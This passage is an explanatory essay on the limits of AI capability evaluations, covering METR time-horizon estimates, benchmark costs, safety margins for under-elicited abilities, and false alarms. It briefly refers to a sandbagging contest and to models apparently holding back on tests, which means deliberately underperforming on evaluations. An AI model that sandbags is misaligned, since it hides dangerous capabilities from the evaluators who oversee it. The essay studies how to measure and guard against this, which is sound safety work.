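The measurements had already become much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explained that Claude Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's earlier tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the test couldn't support a claim that the model was unable to do a 40-hour job.

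New tasks are expensive because people have to do them too. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists try each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design.

The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that counting people's failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better at showing how fast models are improving than at showing exactly what a given model can't do, which is what a claim of absence requires.

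Some work also needs a person to judge it because a computer can't check it automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. That suggests a real weakness, but evaluators can't easily repeat such a test with hundreds of prompts and attempts.

### Safety margins and false alarms

Since a test score is a lower limit on what a model can do, evaluators can leave a margin for abilities the test missed. Suppose they would consider a model dangerous if it could complete 60% of a set of tasks, and they think better elicitation might add 15 percentage points to the measured score. They should call for safeguards once that score reaches 45%.

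The margin has to cover improvements that people discover after the test. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues studied techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts and tools. They estimated that most of these improved the model as much as training it with five times the computing power would have, and that some matched a twentyfold increase. A developer can later add safeguards to a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

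Developers have acted on this reasoning. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) planned early-warning tests that would leave a buffer before a model reached a dangerous level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections even though it hadn't established that the model needed them. It said it could clearly rule out the danger for earlier models but not for this one.

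The objection to margins is that they flag harmless models. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and a margin wide enough to catch all five also flags 20 of the other 95. Four out of five flagged models are then harmless. Their developers face extra cost and delay, filters on the models may block legitimate biologists, and people may start to ignore the warnings. The sandbagging contest shows that this worry is realistic. The evaluators accused no harmless models in the easier practice round, but in the main round they at first accused all three.

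Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged model. If missing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one, safeguards are worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. An unnecessary filter on certain virology questions does so little harm that a chance of about 1% can justify it. Withholding a harmless model altogether does far more harm, so that step should require stronger evidence.

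Some apparent false alarms also disappear when the claim is stated precisely. If training on one demonstration raises a harmless model's score by 10 points, the gain is misleading evidence that the model was holding back. But anyone who can download the model can train it the same way, so the higher score is the one that matters for a model with public weights. If outsiders can only send prompts to the model, the score before training may be closer to what they could get from it, provided the evaluators have tried as hard as the outsiders will.
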